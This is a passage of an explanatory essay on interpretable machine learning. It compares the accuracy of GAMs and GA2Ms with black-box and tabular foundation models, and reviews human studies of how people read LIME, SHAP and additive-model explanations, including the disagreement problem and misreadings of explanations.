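Rudin's other example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data. This is a strong argument for using a readable model during development, but not necessarily for deploying one. A team could use a GAM to clean its data, then train a black box on the cleaned data and deploy whichever model predicts better.

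Rudin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect readable models to be accurate. For many tabular datasets, a large number of different models come close to the lowest achievable error, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that some are readable. They add that some uses, such as advertising, probably don't need interpretable models because the stakes are low.

### Replies

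Many people who want an explanation have no power to replace the model. A defendant can't ask the court to use three rules instead of COMPAS, and an outside auditor has to examine the score that a company sells. Rudin accepts that this is a major obstacle and sees policy as the only way around it, because a company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if a free formula did the same job.

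Rudin suggests two rules. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company could escape this ban by showing even a tiny advantage, so regulators would have to decide how large an advantage justifies secrecy or complexity. The second would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule is easier to apply and would at least document the difference in accuracy.

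The accuracy gap is sometimes large. On one of the pneumonia datasets from the 1990s, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Choosing the regression avoided hidden errors like the one about asthma, but it meant misjudging more often which patients were in danger. A modern GAM might have closed much of that gap, since it can fit curves that logistic regression cannot.

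The replacement may also be unreadable. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The GA2M for pneumonia has 56 terms, and the one for hospital readmission has 4,456. Defenders of GAMs can answer that the model adds its terms together, so a reader can examine them one at a time. For a model with fewer than 100 terms, Caruana and colleagues would show them all in a scrollable list sorted by importance, with a histogram beside each graph to show how much data supports it. That seems reasonable for 56 terms. With thousands, the model is readable only in principle, and its accuracy is little guide to how much accuracy a hospital would lose by insisting on a model its doctors can check.

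Finally, interpretable models can take more work. Rudin acknowledges that they often require expert knowledge and hard computation, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train. EBMs avoid most of this extra work. In the comparison, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the two most accurate methods for predicting quantities.

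### The 2015 comparison

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with two black-box models, a random forest and LogitBoost, which combines many boosted trees. The table lists the AUCs on held-out patients.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
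| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M scored highest on pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost on readmission. Most of its advantage over logistic regression came from replacing straight lines with curves, which added 0.011 on pneumonia and 0.027 on readmission. The pair terms added less than 0.004 on each.

The models' AUCs on the pneumonia data are too close to rank them reliably. The test set had 4,352 patients, of whom perhaps 470 died, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models were tested on the same patients, but the AUCs span less than 0.015. The safest conclusion is that the GA2M lost no noticeable accuracy. It also roughly matched the neural network that researchers had been afraid to use in the 1990s, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset.

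### Newer benchmarks

Two medical datasets are weak evidence about tables in general, and black boxes have improved since 2015. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with linear or logistic regression, decision trees and five black boxes: random forests, two boosted-tree methods (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two kinds of neural network. They used 20 datasets, ten with yes-or-no outcomes and ten with numerical outcomes. To make the comparison fair, they searched for good settings for every method, which took 68,500 model runs. They also judged how readable the models were, based on properties such as smoothness and the number of features used.

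They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This refutes the belief that only a black box can be accurate. A black box could still do better on a particular table, so the conclusion is weaker than a claim that using a GAM never reduces accuracy.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. It also found that neither kind was consistently better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more predictors, but their advantage shrank over time. When a paper reported several models of one kind, the review used the best result, which may favour whichever kind the original researchers had tuned more. Many papers also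 left out details such as the size of the network. Boosted trees, which have long been strong on tabular data, would be a harder comparison for additive models than ordinary neural networks.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* includes a much larger test against such opponents. It adds CoGA2M, the GA2M with a term for every pair of features, to TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables with stored results for about 30 other methods. CoGA2M came 11th of 29 on the 100 tables where the target is a number, and 7th of 32 on both the 120 tables with two classes and the 80 with more than two. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes this as the top third, although 11th of 29 falls just outside it. CoGA2M ran with fixed settings while the other models were extensively tuned, so it might do better if it were tuned too.

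These results are respectable for an additive model, but on tables with many columns the model has far too many heat maps to read, and versions with only curves did less well in early trials. The benchmark therefore shows that pair terms are enough to compete with most black boxes, but leaves open whether a model with a readable number of them would do as well.

Modelling pairs of features is not always enough. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate. *Rethinking GA2Ms* includes results on data from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, where the effect of turning one joint depends on the angles of the others. CoGA2M had an R² of 0.61 on this data, compared with 0.82 for LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method. In predicting the strength of concrete, CoGA2M did slightly better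 than LightGBM, with an R² of 0.93 against 0.91.

The newest rivals are *tabular foundation models* such as TabPFN. Their developers train a large network in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The network then takes in a new table's training rows and predicts outcomes for its other rows without any further training. On a set of small regression tables, Jia and colleagues ranked six models by average error, with 1 as the best possible rank:

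| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Spline GAM with the same four interactions | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

The EBM beat boosted trees with unrestricted interactions, and with only four interactions it was still small enough to read. However, it had help from TabPFN, which Jia and colleagues used to find the interactions. The spline GAM had the same help but ranked below plain linear regression, so one inaccurate GAM doesn't show that additive models are unsuitable. Ranks also don't show how large the differences between models are.

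For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 as realistic tests, and ran 16 models on them, including an EBM. Foundation models dominated on small tables. On the rest, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees once the researchers had averaged many tuned versions of each. Combining different kinds of model did better still. Averaging hurts readability less for GAMs than for other models, because the average of several sums of curves is another sum of curves, but a mixture of trees, networks and foundation models is extremely hard to read.

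Newer foundation models can handle larger tables. The analyst firm AIMultiple tested several on tables that mix numbers and categories. With 1,001 to 10,000 rows, the best foundation model had an average AUC of 85.5%, compared with 83.4% for CatBoost, the best older method. With more than 10,000 rows, the best foundation model averaged 89.2%, compared with 87.6% for LightGBM. If a good GA2M is roughly level with boosted trees, as the other benchmarks suggest, a hospital that insists on a GA2M may now be giving up about two points of AUC. This is a rough guess, because it combines results from different datasets. The gap is larger than the one between the GA2M and its rivals in 2015, but far smaller than the nine points the pneumonia researchers gave up on one of their datasets.

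### Patients unlike those in the training data

All these benchmarks test models on rows that resemble their training data, but a hospital's future patients may not resemble the data its model was trained on. Erickson and colleagues deliberately left such cases for later work. There is some reason to expect GAMs to handle them better. If the training data contain no patients in their fifties with high cholesterol, they may still contain many people in their fifties and many with high cholesterol. The GAM's curves for age and cholesterol would then both be based on data, even though the combination is new.

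*Rethinking GA2Ms* tests this idea by cutting a region out of the middle of a table, training on the rows outside it and testing on the rows inside. The researchers used a search program to look for regions where a simple predictor did especially badly. They then compared how much the R² of CoGA2M and LightGBM fell from an ordinary test to the hard one. They used 22 tables with numerical columns and a quantity to predict, after excluding those on which the comparison seemed uninformative.

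CoGA2M's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 tables, and on average it fell by 0.247 less. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.49, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but two tables account for much of it. Without them, the average is about 0.10. On one, a table of interest rates and other financial figures, CoGA2M kept an R² of 0.90 while LightGBM fell to −0.28. CoGA2M's largest advantage was on the other, a table of laptop prices, where LightGBM fell to −2.36 and CoGA2M fell to −0.01, which is no better than always predicting the average price.

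The exclusions matter even more. One rule removed every table on which both models had an R² below zero in the hard test, on the grounds that both had failed. But CoGA2M failed much worse on two tables of computer activity, where its R² was −111 and −232 while LightGBM's was about −5.5. An R² of −111 means that the squared error was 112 times what it would be from always guessing the average. Adding these two tables back would turn CoGA2M's average advantage of 0.247 into a deficit of more than 13, although it would still do better on most tables.

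A likely reason is that splines, and especially products of splines, can take extreme values where there are no data to constrain them, while boosted trees tend to predict values close to those in their training data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* shows curves and heat maps that change steeply in regions without data. So the evidence favours this GA2M for typical gaps in the data but not for the worst cases, which may matter most in a hospital. A reader can at least check the curves and heat maps for such steep changes beforehand.

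The experiment also tests only one kind of change, in which the patients are new but the relationships stay the same. If a hospital stopped sending asthmatics to intensive care, the relationship between asthma and death would change, and a GAM, like any other model trained on the old records, would get their risk wrong.

### Images, sound and text

A GAM is not a serious alternative to a neural network on raw photographs. A 224-by-224-pixel picture would need 50,176 curves, each showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the prediction. A dog can stand anywhere in a photograph, so the brightness of one pixel carries almost no information by itself. The useful information lies in how thousands of pixels relate to one another, which single-feature curves and pair terms can't capture. A single sample from a sound recording is just as uninformative. Individual words carry more meaning, but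 a model that adds up one contribution per word can't represent how "not" changes the meaning of "good", and covering a whole vocabulary with pair terms would take millions of them.

For such data, Rudin and colleagues recommend other interpretable models, such as neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples. They maintain that these need not lose accuracy either, but benchmarks of GAMs cannot test that claim.

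Some tables also contain columns that a neural network has extracted from raw data. If a network measures a tumour's size on a scan and a GAM uses that measurement to predict survival, a doctor can read the curve for tumour size and dispute it. But the measurement still comes from a black box, and the doctor can check it only by looking at the scan.

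## What people learn from these explanations

A readable model or a faithful explanation is useful only if people read it correctly. Doctors have to interpret a bar chart if their hospital explains its random forest with LIME, or a set of curves if it replaces the forest with a GAM. Only experiments with people can show whether they learn something true from either one.

### Spotting a bad classifier

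Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such experiments for the paper that introduced LIME. The first used two versions of the classifier that separates newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. They trained one version on the original messages and the other on the same messages after removing many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. They then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects.

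| Classifier | Newsgroup test messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

One experiment compared two classifiers, and the one with the higher score on the usual test was the worse one to deploy. Crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but had no expertise in machine learning saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a cruder method that deletes words until the classification changes, and the messages were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. Each of these four conditions had 100 workers. Workers did well in all four, and best with LIME and submodular pick. Since the cruder method also worked, much of the benefit may come from showing people any reasonable list of influential words,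 but the experiment had no comparison group that chose without explanations.

In the second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. They passed each of the ten new versions to five more workers, then repeated this step to get 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages and spent only 3.6 minutes on each round. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because it measures whether the classifier improved, not just whether people chose correctly between two. But most people can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, while fewer could say whether a flat ST slope belongs in a model of heart disease.

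In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the other two misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs.

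| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of this change may come from seeing the photographs twice, because no comparison group saw them a second time without explanations. The flaw was also easy to recognise, since snow fills whole patches of a picture and everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. Twelve students had already suspected it. The experiment shows that LIME can expose this kind of flaw, but not how often people would find one that nobody had planted. It also can't show whether explanations would make people distrust a good classifier, because the students never saw one.

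### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output for a new input, an ability that researchers call *simulatability*. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations improve this ability. The study used one neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

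In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. Next, they reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new cases again. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's prediction, and predicted its output for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one.

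Two features of the design make the results more informative than those of earlier tests. First, the explanations never covered the cases that students had to predict. Otherwise they could have given away the answer, since LIME displays a predicted probability. Second, the network was wrong on half of the cases, so knowing which reviews were positive would not have helped students on its own.

The 32 students gave 2,166 answers. On the census data, LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 20. On the reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point from about 63%, with an interval from −9 to 11. The three other explanation methods had no clear effect on either dataset, and neither did a display that combined all four.

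The LIME result for tables is encouraging but may be due to chance. The study tested ten combinations of method and data, and if no method had any effect, the chance that at least one combination would pass the usual significance test would be about 40%. Each combination also had only a handful of students. The intervals are wide, so the other methods may also have helped.

LIME's explanation of one review shows how the method can mislead a reader. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified it as negative when three of its words were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME listed five words from the original, including the three that were replaced, but none had a weight above 0.04, and the intercept was 0.91. A reader would reasonably conclude that no edit to those words could change the classification. Across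 all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this review were correct after students had seen an explanation.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got some of the highest ratings for both kinds of data, 5.4 for the table and 4.8 for the reviews, although it barely helped with the reviews. Students who rated an explanation highly were not noticeably more likely to predict the network's behaviour correctly. A small link is possible, but ratings are a poor way to judge whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do.

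### What doctors' opinions can show

Even so, some recent medical studies rely mainly on ratings and opinions. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists reviewed three patients' cases with four kinds of explanation: a SHAP chart of the whole model, a SHAP chart of the individual prediction, a LIME explanation, and statements of how a change in cholesterol would alter the risk. (SHAP is the software family that includes KernelSHAP.) The doctors rated the chart of the whole model highest, at 4.5 out of 5, and their ratings were fairly consistent with one another. But that chart does not explain any particular patient's prediction, and the published ratings don't show whether any of the displays led to a better decision.

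*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which physicians judged a model's sepsis predictions and ranked the features they considered most important before seeing LIME's list. They agreed with the prediction in 87% of cases, and LIME's list shared at least two features with theirs in 69%. This tests whether explanations look plausible to doctors rather than whether they are faithful to the model, since a faithful explanation of a model that relied on the wrong features would score badly. The asthma term in the pneumonia model was valuable because doctors did not expect it.

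The same survey describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers who used a system based on SHAP values. The developers cared most about being able to interpret the model, while the clinicians wanted its explanations to make clinical sense. These aims conflict when a model has learned something medically absurd, because an accurate explanation of it will look wrong to clinicians.

There is even less evidence about doctors reading GAM curves. Two senior physicians reviewed Hegselmann and colleagues' EBM for intensive care, but without a comparison group, the review can't show how much the graphs improved their judgement.

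### Reading curves and heat maps

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes a small 2026 experiment on how well people read the models' graphs. It compared a CALM, which can give a feature several curves, with a GA2M of the same bike-rental data. Twenty-five people, from novices to experts in machine learning, answered two multiple-choice questions about how a change in the hour would affect predicted rentals. They answered once from the CALM's curves and once from the GA2M's curve and heat maps.

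| | CALM | GA2M |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions, everyone | 54% | 34% |
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert users | 65% | 31% |

The people who designed CALMs also designed this comparison. Every participant used the CALM first, after a warm-up that had no equivalent for the GA2M. By the time they reached the heat maps, participants may have been tired or still thinking in terms of the curves, but practice with similar questions could also have helped them. The order could therefore have favoured either model.

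On the question about 50 rentals, only three of the 25 people succeeded with the heat maps, which is slightly worse than guessing among eight options. Experts did no better with heat maps than novices. This weakens the usual case for a GA2M, that anyone can look at its terms. Answering the question requires adding a curve to values from several heat maps at each hour, which most people evidently couldn't do. The CALM's curves were also not easy to read. On a simpler artificial model, the same people had answered 83% of the warm-up questions correctly, compared with 54% for the bike data. The experiment did not include an ordinary GAM with one curve per feature, which should be the easiest to read.

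Besides reading a graph correctly, people have to notice when it shows something wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model of census incomes, with six problems built into the task. Six participants got a GAM's graphs and five got SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, yet the average participant found only about 2.5 of the six.

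For one of the problems, the researchers changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. This put a spike at 38 in the model's age graph. Four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The GAM's graph was accurate, since the model did predict higher incomes at 38, but this participant took it as a fact about people of that age. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the software because it was popular and publicly available.

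Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw either GAM or SHAP displays. About half saw displays with the feature names swapped, so that the least important features appeared most important. People with GAM displays answered factual questions about the graphs more accurately than those with SHAP displays, and found the task less demanding. Those who saw swapped names had less confidence in the model, and the GAM users among them were more sceptical than the SHAP users.

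Despite that scepticism, people who had seen the nonsensical version were about as willing to deploy the model as those who had seen the real one. Overall, about two thirds considered it ready, 14% were neutral and 18% were against. Respondents had nothing at stake and every group saw displays, so the survey can't show whether the graphs made people more trusting.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, compared people who could see how a model worked with people who could not. The models predicted apartment prices from either two or eight features. People found the smaller models easier to predict, but they were no more willing to follow a model's advice when it was smaller or when they could see how it worked. Seeing how it worked could even make them worse at noticing a serious mistake, which Kaur and colleagues attribute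 to information overload. The models made some large mistakes, such as when the two-feature model predicted 1.19 million for an apartment whose actual price was 649,000. A doctor checking every term of a GAM may similarly have less attention left for the patient, although estimating apartment prices is very different from practicing medicine.

### When two methods disagree

Someone who explains the same prediction with LIME and KernelSHAP may get different lists of features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the sizes of the numbers given to features were not comparable between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest,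 in what order and with what sign.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose that two methods list these four features as the most important for one heart patient, with the sign showing whether each raises or lowers the predicted risk:

| Place | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ST slope (+) | ST slope (+) |
| 2 | chest pain during exercise (−) | chest pain during exercise (+) |
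| 3 | age (+) | cholesterol (+) |
| 4 | cholesterol (+) | maximum heart rate (−) |

The lists share three features out of four, so their *feature agreement* is 0.75. Two features have the same rank in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 0.5. Two shared features have the same sign, so *sign agreement* is also 0.5. Only ST slope matches in both rank and sign, so *signed rank agreement* is 0.25. Krishna and colleagues also used two measures that compare the order of all the features, or of any set the user cares about.

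They applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a model's slopes. On the COMPAS data, the methods often shared most of their top five features, but with only seven features in total, two random lists of five would share 71% on average. The order of the features is more revealing. When the black box was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants.

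The methods disagreed more on news articles, where the features were words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words were in the same place on both lists. But on photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95. The methods also tended to disagree more for neural networks than for logistic regression.

Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues drew enough samples for the explanations to stop changing. A disagreement also doesn't prove that either method has failed. In the review "not good", the word "good" had a LIME weight and a Shapley value with opposite signs, and both were correct because they measure different things. A user who knows which measure matters can choose the method that provides it.

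Practitioners seldom seem to choose that way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions to another 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP two thirds of the time it was an option, and a gradient-based method called Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well an explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, people said that LIME and SHAP were the methods to use for tabular data.

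Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because a person who expects a model to be fair may discard the explanation that shows it relies on race. In the first set of interviews, a data scientist described two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second.

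Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people, who said they encountered disagreements at work and were asked how they handled them. Seven described rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, but it is plausible that people have no common procedure.

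*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that explanation methods agree more about it, with a setting that controls how much agreement to require. Someone who has bought a finished model can't use this approach. It also changes the model to suit the explanations. Two methods can still agree and both be misleading, as LIME and the Shapley values were for one of the small models discussed earlier.

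### From the model to the world

The data scientist who accepted the spike at 38 treated a fact about a model as a fact about people. Researchers make the same mistake in published papers. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model, including 109 in leading journals. In 42% of the 150, the researchers drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. Some wrote that a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, and others that one feature mattered more than another. One paper used SHAP values to identify what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

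A conclusion of this kind requires the model to describe the data correctly and the explanation to describe the model correctly. Even if both conditions hold, a reader can misinterpret the number. Suppose that guests' satisfaction really does rise by 2 points for each extra point of cleanliness, and that a linear model has learned this exactly. If the features are independent, the Shapley value for cleanliness is

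$$\phi = 2 \times (\text{this guest's cleanliness score} - \text{average cleanliness score}).$$

If the average cleanliness score is 4, a guest who gave a 3 gets a Shapley value of −2 for cleanliness. This correctly shows that the below-average score lowered the guest's predicted satisfaction. A researcher who concludes that cleanliness has a negative effect is wrong, because higher cleanliness scores raise predicted satisfaction.

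Ragodos and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data in which each feature had a known linear effect. They turned off LIME's bins, which can reverse a coefficient's sign on their own. The explanations still typically failed to match the true effects, often even in sign, and the match worsened as the number of features grew. This happened even when the black box predicted well and had all the relevant features, and the features were unrelated to one another, conditions that rarely all hold in real business data.

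One repair, dividing each Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its average, recovers the slope in the hotel example. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME did not help. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses about the data, then test them by other means. Even a correctly estimated slope would describe only an association, so a hotel manager could not infer from it what extra cleaning would achieve, just as a doctor could not infer from the pneumonia model that asthma protects patients.

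Replacing the black box with a GAM removes the risk that the explanation misrepresents the model, but the GAM may still describe the world inaccurately. For example, Chang and colleagues' GAMs of the COMPAS data were about equally accurate but showed very different effects of race.
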